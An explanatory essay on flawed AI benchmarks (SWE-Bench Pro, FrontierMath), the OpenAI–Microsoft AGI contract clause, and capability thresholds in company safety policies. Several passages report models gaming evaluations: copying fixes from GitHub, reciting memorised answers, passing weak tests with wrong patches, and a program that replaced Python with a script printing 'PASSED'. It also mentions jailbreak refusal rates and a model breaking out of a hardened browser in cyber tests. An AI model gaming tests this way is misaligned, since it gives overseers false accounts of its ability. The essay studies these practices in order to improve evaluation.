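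The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, and the engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Over the same eight months, the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that score.

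| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest broken tasks among those passes | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main flaw was weak tests | 30 | 69 |

Some of these passes come from weak tests that an incomplete fix can satisfy. *TestJack* (2026) describes a task from the Open Library project that asks for a way to move a reader's notes from one book record to another without losing any. The tests meant to catch lost notes checked bookshelves, a different feature, and they passed a patch that didn't do what the task asked.

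Even if the model passed every task with weak tests, it must also have passed at least 26 broken tasks of other kinds by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. A model can sometimes pass a strict test by guessing the expected name from naming conventions in the surrounding code, or by remembering it from training.

A model can also look up the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

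The harness matters here too. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's harness, and gives 59.1% as the best score in Scale's standard harness. A model could score 59.1% without passing any broken tasks, so the arithmetic above doesn't show how models got their scores in the standard harness.

### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI answered with a new version of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale, reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which left 642.

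| Defect | Tasks repaired or discarded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | The instructions lead to the name "Sample.app" but the test expects "Sample" |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | The instructions specify one type of input and the test supplies another |
| The tests are too weak | 34 | A storage function that never returns anything useful still passes |
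| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | They tell the model which block of code to change |
| The grading software or its set-up is faulty | 247 | A program is missing, so a test cannot run and counts as failed |
| Other | 21 | Rewording that fixes no defect |

Leaving out the grading software and the "other" row, 212 tasks (29% of the set) had a defect in their instructions or tests. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the categories don't match exactly, and many of Scale's repairs were one-line clarifications of tasks that a model might have passed anyway.

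During the repair, engineers never changed the instructions to fit a wrong test or a test to fit the instructions, and they discarded most tasks whose tests were at fault. When their review led to a correction in the instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the old task nor the original fix wrote a solution from the new text. The correction stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that the final round of audits had flagged, or about two hours per task, which seems like little time for such an influential benchmark.

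Scale also removed models' internet access during tasks, and the grader now applies each patch to a clean copy of the project. Previously, a program could get full marks without changing the project's code by replacing the Python software on the test machine with a script that printed "PASSED".

These repairs left a benchmark on which the best models solve almost every task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and its Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. On a "Hard" selection of 51 tasks, Opus 5 missed one. The benchmark therefore can't show which of the leading models programs better, though it still separates weaker models, since the lowest of the eleven systems scored 87.2% on the full set and 52.9% on the hard one.

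The repaired tasks have faults too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of them and found 23 in which a wrong patch could pass the tests. One such patch was a table of the queries that the tests used.

### Was OpenAI choosing its own yardstick?

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it condemned. In February The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially the makers of open models. A July article on the Chinese news portal Sina, *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), was blunter, with a title that begins "Double standard?!" It reported that commenters had noticed that OpenAI disowned Pro just after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5 on it.

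OpenAI stood to gain from Pro's replacement. GPT-5.5 did unusually badly on Pro in the rankings of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 31 points, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. When the firm replaced Pro with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

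But Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, weeks before OpenAI's retraction, and for a different reason. It had found models copying solutions from the projects' recorded history. The blogger's warning came even earlier. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI itself had attached a note to GPT-5.5's Pro score in April, mentioning evidence of memorisation. And Scale repaired or removed two-thirds of its own product, though it had reason to defend it.

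The February version of the charge fits the evidence less well. OpenAI caught its own GPT-5.2, among other models, reciting answers. It also recommended a test from Scale, which is part-owned by its competitor Meta, while it was phasing out its own purchases from Scale, as Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported. After the repair, both of Anthropic's leading models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (96.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (95.5%).

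The published evidence therefore supports OpenAI's claim that Pro was faulty, but it gives much less indication of why OpenAI audited the benchmark when it did. A company has little reason to audit a benchmark it is winning on, so even a sound finding can come at a convenient time for the company. OpenAI could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing its verdict on each task, so that others could remove the broken tasks and check whether Grok 4.5 still beat GPT-5.5 on the rest. Ganhotra notes that it published only the totals.

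The charge applies more strongly to the company-owned benchmarks that tend to fill the gap. OpenAI named no replacement for Pro in July and called on others to build one. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, it had already reported 73.1% on a private coding benchmark called Expert-SWE, without giving results for any other company's model or explaining how it had checked the tasks. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also advertised scores on their own benchmarks. A company that owns a test, keeps it secret and is the only one to run it can revise it at any time without anyone else noticing.

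### FrontierMath version 2

Epoch AI handled its revision more openly. On 12 June 2026 it released version 2 of FrontierMath, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Tiers 1–3 went from 300 problems to 295, and the harder Tier 4 from 50 to 43. Faults had affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4, even though expert mathematicians had written and checked every problem.

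Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. It reports that all scores rose, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The FrontierMath ranking stayed stable because errors in the answer key rarely change the order of the models. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so an error in the key marks the right answer wrong for every model. This lowers all the scores, and more for models that would have solved more of the affected problems. SWE-Bench Pro also had faults that raised scores, and some models exploited them more than others, so removing those faults could change the ranking.

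If all 147 faulty problems in version 1 of FrontierMath had wrong answer keys, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. Some errors may not have affected the answer, so the maximum possible score was probably somewhat higher. GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups of problems in Tiers 1–3 work out at about 50%, so it may have been much closer to that maximum than it seemed.

Epoch's holdout comparisons also used version 1. GPT-5.2 Pro scored better on the Tier 4 problems withheld from OpenAI than on those OpenAI had. If faults were more common among the problems OpenAI had, that could explain part of the difference. Rerunning the comparison on the corrected problems would show whether it does.

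Epoch AI keeps version 1 available and gives the number of corrections and removals in a dated changelog. The changelog does not describe how the audit worked or identify who carried it out, and outsiders cannot examine the private problems.

### A procedure for revising a benchmark

A reviser should first decide what counts as proof of an error, since engineers and AI agents reviewing the same SWE-Bench Pro tasks disagreed on about 50 of them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a demanding standard in its audit of 2,265 coding tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym. To show that a test is too strict, the auditors must write a different, reasonable solution and run it to confirm that the test rejects it. To show that a test is too weak, they need a patch that passes the test and an example on which the patch fails. Someone still has to judge whether the alternative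 solution is reasonable, so the audit used Claude and GPT, which come from rival companies, and had them review each other's evidence where they disagreed. Both systems confirmed 963 of the 1,091 tasks whose tests were marked as too strict.

The reviser should also check some of the tasks that models pass. Auditing only the failures will find most of the tests that are too strict but miss those that are too weak. Checking a random sample of all tasks is the simplest safeguard, and it gives an error rate that applies to the whole benchmark.

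That error rate should appear next to the score, together with the number of tasks audited and how the auditors chose them. "82 flawed tasks among 138 that o3 often failed, with 362 not audited" is clumsier than "59.4%" but harder to misreport. Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit results, the hidden requirements, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. He would also apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks, where readers need it most.

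Version numbers matter even for small changes. In February 2026, Scale AI removed some outdated hidden tests from *SWE-Bench Pro*, according to the benchmark's GitHub page. Some of these tests required the year to be 2025, so correct patches would have started failing them on 1 January 2026. Scale did not issue a numbered release for the change, so a reader cannot tell from a score which set of tests produced it.

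Other evaluators add to the confusion. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on 484 of the 500 tasks, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a separate copy of the dataset that the center prepared for its own tests. Another team's repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, is easy to confuse with both SWE-Bench Pro V2 and SWE-bench Verified. Humanity's Last Exam now has a reissue with a clearly different name, HLE-Diamond, so the new scores are unlikely to end up in the same column as the old ones.

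After a revision, somebody has to score the older models again, or readers will mistake a jump caused by the repair for progress in AI. If the revision changed only the answer key or the grading software, the reviser can regrade saved answers without running the models again. If it changed the instructions, the models need to attempt the tasks again, and some older models may no longer be available. For those, the reviser can publish a score on the tasks that didn't change. A reviser who has also closed a loophole, as Scale did by cutting off internet access, should not reuse saved answers, because some of them may have been copied.

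The outside reviewers should include people with opposite interests. A developer whose model does badly will look for tests that are too strict, and its rival will look for leaks. This is difficult when the questions are secret, because a rival that sees them gains an advantage. A benchmark's owner could show each reviewer a different random sample and then retire those questions, or use mathematicians and engineers with no ties to any developer. Either way, the owner needs the right to show the questions to outsiders. Epoch could not do this for most of FrontierMath without OpenAI's permission.

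People who use a benchmark also need a way to challenge it. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole public set, concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and reported this on Scale's GitHub page, but received no reply. An owner could promise an answer within 30 days and publish each challenge with its outcome. Many challenges will fail. In their last round, Scale's engineers left 45 of the 200 flagged tasks unchanged because the complaints did not hold up, and more than half of those complaints were that the instructions gave away the answer. Publishing the failed challenges too would show developers that the owner does not accept every complaint that would raise their scores.

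A benchmark's owner should set the conditions for retiring it before any company has a stake in the timing. One reasonable condition is that the leading models' margins of error overlap near the top of the scale. Another is that the share of faulty tasks exceeds the gap between the models people want to compare. SWE-bench Verified met the second condition long before February 2026. A retired benchmark can remain useful for smaller and cheaper models if its page includes the date of retirement, the reason for it and a warning against using the benchmark to rank the best models.

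## Putting a definition into a contract: the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

The owner of a benchmark can usually correct it alone, but changing a definition in a contract requires everyone who signed to agree, and each of them will first work out what the change is worth to them. From 2019 to April 2026, the main agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest early investor, made the two companies' rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. They rewrote this "AGI clause" twice and then dropped it.

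Aguilera Briones proposes auditing any definition of AGI by asking who wrote it, who stands to gain, who certifies a claim, whether an outsider verifies the claim and who may revise the definition. Only OpenAI and Microsoft could revise the definition in the AGI clause, because it was their contract. The answers to the other four questions changed over time.

| Period | Test for AGI | Who declared it | Who verified it | What Microsoft would have lost |
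|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Nobody | Access to the technology |
| From 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Apparently still the board | Not reported | Access to the technology |
| From October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI | An independent expert panel | Exclusive rights, research methods and the revenue share |
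| From April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

### 2019: the board decides

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the AGI clause's wording from that point. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page agreement defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

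OpenAI supplied the definition, and its board decided when a system met it. Declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to the technology, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. The board had a reason to be careful, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers and would have put both at risk by declaring AGI early.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, according to The Information, because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. That probably explains why an important contract included such a loose clause, since neither side had much reason to spend time on the wording of something it didn't expect to happen during the agreement.

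### 2023: $100 billion in profit

By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and losing access would have hurt much more. That year the companies reportedly agreed on a new test for AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. It said OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

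This makes sense as a repayment term, since OpenAI could not take its technology away until it could pay its investors everything it had promised them. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from the same period set a target return of $92 billion. If the two figures describe the same entitlements, Microsoft's share made up most of the $100 billion.

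The reported threshold is a poor test of AI, because a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, while a system that could do any job might earn very little if rivals sold something similar at cost. The threshold may also have risen over time. California Insider reports that Microsoft's target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Even without inflation, four annual 20% increases would turn $92 billion into about $191 billion. If the AGI test followed the investors' maximum, as its reported wording suggests, the test would have become harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

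The reported profit test concerned the ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to make a forecast. That would have made it harder to verify than a test of profits already earned, which accountants can add up and which sounds easier to verify than "most economically valuable work". OpenAI stood to gain if the test was met and could have cited its own projections, while Microsoft stood to gain if it was not met and could have called them optimistic.

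### October 2025: an expert panel

OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, and the negotiations took nearly a year. The two companies announced a deal on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

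The announcement also reduced the verdict's effect on the contract. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verification of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. It would also have ended the revenue share, for which the announcement gave no other end date, and Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to the models through its cloud service, Azure.

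Some news reports did not reflect this change. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) still described the clause as one that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, though by then it applied only to Microsoft's access to the research methods.

The announcement used three different triggers for ending terms of the deal. Exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, with no mention of who decides. The revenue share and research rights lasted until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also faced a limit on the computing power it could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. That limit applied "prior to AGI being declared", so a declaration might have lifted it even if the panel then rejected the claim. The contract may well be more precise than its summary. If it isn't, the two companies could have disagreed about the consequences of a declaration even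 if they agreed about the technology.

At least under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process. The panel could reject a declaration, but Microsoft could not ask it to rule on a system that OpenAI had not declared to be AGI. This would not matter for most of the consequences, because OpenAI gained from having a declaration confirmed. The exception was the computing limit, which restrained Microsoft, a competitor, for as long as OpenAI declared nothing.

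Public officials reviewed the restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety, but he didn't mention the definition of AGI. The clause was originally meant to benefit humanity by keeping AGI out of a commercial licence, yet nobody representing the public had a recognised say in how the companies rewrote it.

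### What a verdict was worth

The reported 20% revenue share gives a rough idea of how much a yes or a no was worth. The share ran in both directions. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The following example rests on assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic:

- OpenAI has $50 billion a year in revenue subject to the share.
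- Microsoft sells $10 billion a year of OpenAI's models.
- Both payments stop at once when the panel verifies AGI.
- Revenue doesn't grow, and a dollar in 2030 is worth as much as a dollar today.

| Payments from 2028 to 2030 | AGI verified at the end of 2027 | AGI not verified by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Microsoft | $0 | $30 billion |
| Microsoft to OpenAI | $0 | $6 billion |
| Net gain to Microsoft | $0 | $24 billion |

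On these figures, a yes from the panel would be worth $24 billion to OpenAI, and raising its probability by one percentage point would be worth $240 million. Either company could therefore justify spending far more to influence the panel than the panel would cost to run. A month's delay would be worth about $670 million to Microsoft.

Microsoft's loss would be smaller than OpenAI's gain, because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. If every dollar OpenAI saved made the company a dollar more valuable, Microsoft would get back about $2.2 billion of the $8 billion it lost each year. It would still have a strong interest in a finding that AGI had not been reached. The example also leaves out exclusivity and the research methods, which may have been worth more than the revenue share.

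### What the companies did not publish about the panel

When the panel was announced, TechRadar asked who would sit on it, who would choose them and how they would decide. On 27 February 2026 the two companies issued another joint statement, which OpenAI (2026) published on its website. It confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", without describing either. Readers still did not know whether the unchanged definition was the one from 2019, the $100 billion test or some combination. The announcements also left out:

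- **Members.** The companies named nobody and gave no number, and did not state what fields the members would come from. Economists would probably judge "most economically valuable work" differently from machine-learning researchers.
- **Selection and pay.** If both companies had to approve each member, either could have held up the panel by objecting. There was also no rule about members who owned shares in one of the companies or hoped to work for it.
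- **Criteria.** The panel might have had its own tests, or only a sentence to interpret.
- **Access.** Members might have worked with OpenAI's models directly, or only read what OpenAI submitted. It is also unclear whether Microsoft could have put in evidence of its own.
- **Timing and appeal.** There was no published deadline, and no indication of whether the losing side could go to court, or how soon OpenAI could try again after a rejection.

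The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake would still be making the decision. That goes a little further than the announcement supports, since an independent panel could have ruled against either company. But the announcement left out the details needed to judge whether the panel was independent.

### Why the clause disappeared

On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

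Some evidence suggests that the clause ended because nobody can certify AGI. Axios' *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026) reports that both companies found the trigger too vague. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to the panel.

The timing points to a commercial cause, though. The clause had been vague for almost seven years, and the companies had reaffirmed it only two months earlier, on the day Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the April negotiations began over OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate the Azure contract. Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action.

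OpenAI was also exploring an IPO. Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* reports a cap of $38 billion and expects it to make the company more attractive to investors. In the example above, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft about $37 billion net between April 2026 and the end of 2030 under the old terms if the panel never verified AGI. Under the new terms it would pay $38 billion, assuming the cap counts only payments made after April. The totals are almost the same, but the new payments stop after 2030, while the old ones would have continued until a panel verified AGI. The cap also saves OpenAI a great deal of money if its revenue grows.

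Microsoft also got something it valued. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with its position told The Irish Times, adding that the company no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause. That fear doesn't show that Microsoft thought the trigger couldn't be defined. It would have had even more reason to negotiate its way out if the companies had had a precise test and OpenAI's models had been close to passing it.

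So the Amazon deal probably explains why the companies renegotiated in April, and the uncertainty about AGI helps explain why both were willing to give up the clause. The case is weak evidence about whether a panel could certify AGI, because OpenAI never made a declaration for a panel to examine.

The Amazon deal may contain a similar trigger. Before the deal was announced, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire found in the regulatory filings that Amazon must invest its remaining $35 billion if OpenAI goes public or reaches a certain milestone, which the public version omits. If OpenAI reaches the milestone, Amazon would have five business days to pay.

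Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the milestone is something other than AGI. That may be right, but Altman was describing deals that stop at AGI, and this milestone would start a payment. If the milestone is AGI, billions of dollars for OpenAI would again depend on a finding that AGI had been reached, under a definition that nobody outside the deal can read.

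### What a workable clause would need

The parties should first decide what they want the clause to do. Microsoft wanted a return on its investment, which a date or a sum of money can secure without any mention of AGI. OpenAI originally wanted to keep the most powerful systems out of a commercial licence, which a date does not do because nobody knows when such systems will arrive. The April terms settled the financial terms but gave up OpenAI's original aim, since Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 however capable the models become.

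If the parties still want a capability trigger, they need to attach the test to the contract, specifying the tasks, the harness, the people the system must outperform and the margin of error. A contract that runs for years will outlast most benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after less than five months. The parties should therefore choose who can replace an outdated test when they sign, before either knows which replacement would help it. By contrast, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist have set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 but plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, The Decoder reports. That may be acceptable for a research goal, but a partner whose licence depended on the definition could hardly accept it.

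The contract also has to specify what counts as a declaration. In September 2026, just over four months after the clause was removed, OpenAI's president told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. If the October terms had still applied, lawyers on both sides would have had to decide whether his statement of personal belief was a declaration by OpenAI. Requiring a written notice approved by the board would avoid that dispute. Either party should be able to give notice, so that neither company can avoid the question by staying silent.

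How much access the panel needs depends on which company wants it to confirm AGI. If OpenAI makes the declaration, the panel mainly has to check that the test was fair. If Microsoft asks for a ruling that OpenAI doesn't want, OpenAI could submit a weaker model, so the panel would also need to see OpenAI's internal results.

Commercial arbitration has standard ways to choose and pay a panel. Each company could pick one member, and those two could pick the chair. The companies could pay equal fees in advance, whatever the verdict, and limit appeals to bias or a serious procedural error. If the panel had 90 days to rule, the disputed payments in the example would come to about $2 billion, which a bank could hold until the ruling.

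The amount of money that depends on the verdict is harder to manage, because even an honest panel will make mistakes near the threshold. The parties could reduce that amount by having the revenue share drop by five percentage points at each of four thresholds, instead of falling from 20% to nothing on one verdict. In the example, each verdict would then be worth $2 billion a year instead of $8 billion. Any threshold not reached by an agreed date would lapse, and the payments would end on that date anyway.

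## Thresholds in company safety policies and in law

Under the AGI clause, a finding about an AI system would have changed who paid whom. Companies and legislators use similar findings to decide when a developer has to take precautions. The trigger is called a capability threshold, which is either a level of ability or a proxy for it, such as the computing power used in training. For example, the invented chemistry company might promise to add filters before selling its model if the model ever gives serious help to someone making a nerve agent.

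Crossing a threshold can increase the computing power a developer needs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer that can amend its own threshold may be able to avoid this overhead.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second covers models that could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically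 speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

Anthropic's staff assess the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

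Anthropic must get an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. The first condition is a weakness because, if Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model had not crossed the threshold, it would not have to get the review that might catch the mistake. Since April the Trust has been able to demand a review on its own initiative, which partly addresses this.

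Anthropic's rules for reviewers are stricter than most of those in the evaluators' contracts with OpenAI. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

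### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. The research threshold has changed more than any other.

| Version | Research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A new threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
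| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI's effective computing power |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Includes compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count |

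On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

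The July amendment matters when something else slows progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain would otherwise have taken two years, but under the amendment this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might well continue.

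That is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but it leaves much to the company's judgement. An outsider checking the finding would need to know how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Nobody can observe that, and Anthropic is far better placed to estimate it. The wording also settles an open question in a way that can delay the point at which the threshold counts as crossed, and therefore the compulsory outside review. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize" and that an earlier or more easily measured one might be sensible.

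Previously, if a model had crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic's duties would have included explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Risk Reports must now cover that risk whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

### Why Anthropic's promise changed too

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

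Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI says it thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Both reactions seem right. A promise that a company can withdraw in a single board meeting was never as strong as it looked, but because the promise was public, outsiders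 could at least see the company withdraw it.

A company can also make smaller changes after having trouble following a rule. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this, and the next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. The company says the shorter interval led to rushed testing, which is plausible, although an outside rule-maker might first have asked the company to add staff.

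### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety policy, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the EU.

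OpenAI's framework describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, and says the company "may" consult outside experts on it. OpenAI publishes material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of the update, whereas Anthropic has to publish changes to its own policy by the date they take effect.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, though the threshold has partly returned through law. Under the 2023 version, a model would have reached the category's top level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi disagreed, arguing that no response by society could cope with a model that persuasive and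 that a company has to track such risks long before they become problems.

OpenAI has brought back manipulation as a risk category because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess that risk. "Harmful manipulation" is now one of the four risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI has set tiers for the other three but no threshold for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

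AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version clearly better organised but underspecified. It pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the framework commits the company to little. AINews, in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, reported another new provision that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies can therefore now cite a competitor's conduct as a reason for doing less.

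### Astra crosses a threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any work on the model that did not meet new security requirements.

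OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with a firm finding that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because of possible contamination, OpenAI's staff built a private set of 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

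One browser and one operating system may not be "many" systems, so OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold. It chose the stricter reading, which meant delays. But in the same announcement OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, a finding that served its own interest. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests it should refuse, up from 59% for Sol, so about one in twelve still got past the model itself. Further layers of filtering may stop many of those.

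OpenAI released Astra two days later, restricting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had written the threshold, judged whether the model crossed it and judged whether the remedy was adequate. Outside groups could test the model, but none had the authority to overrule these decisions.

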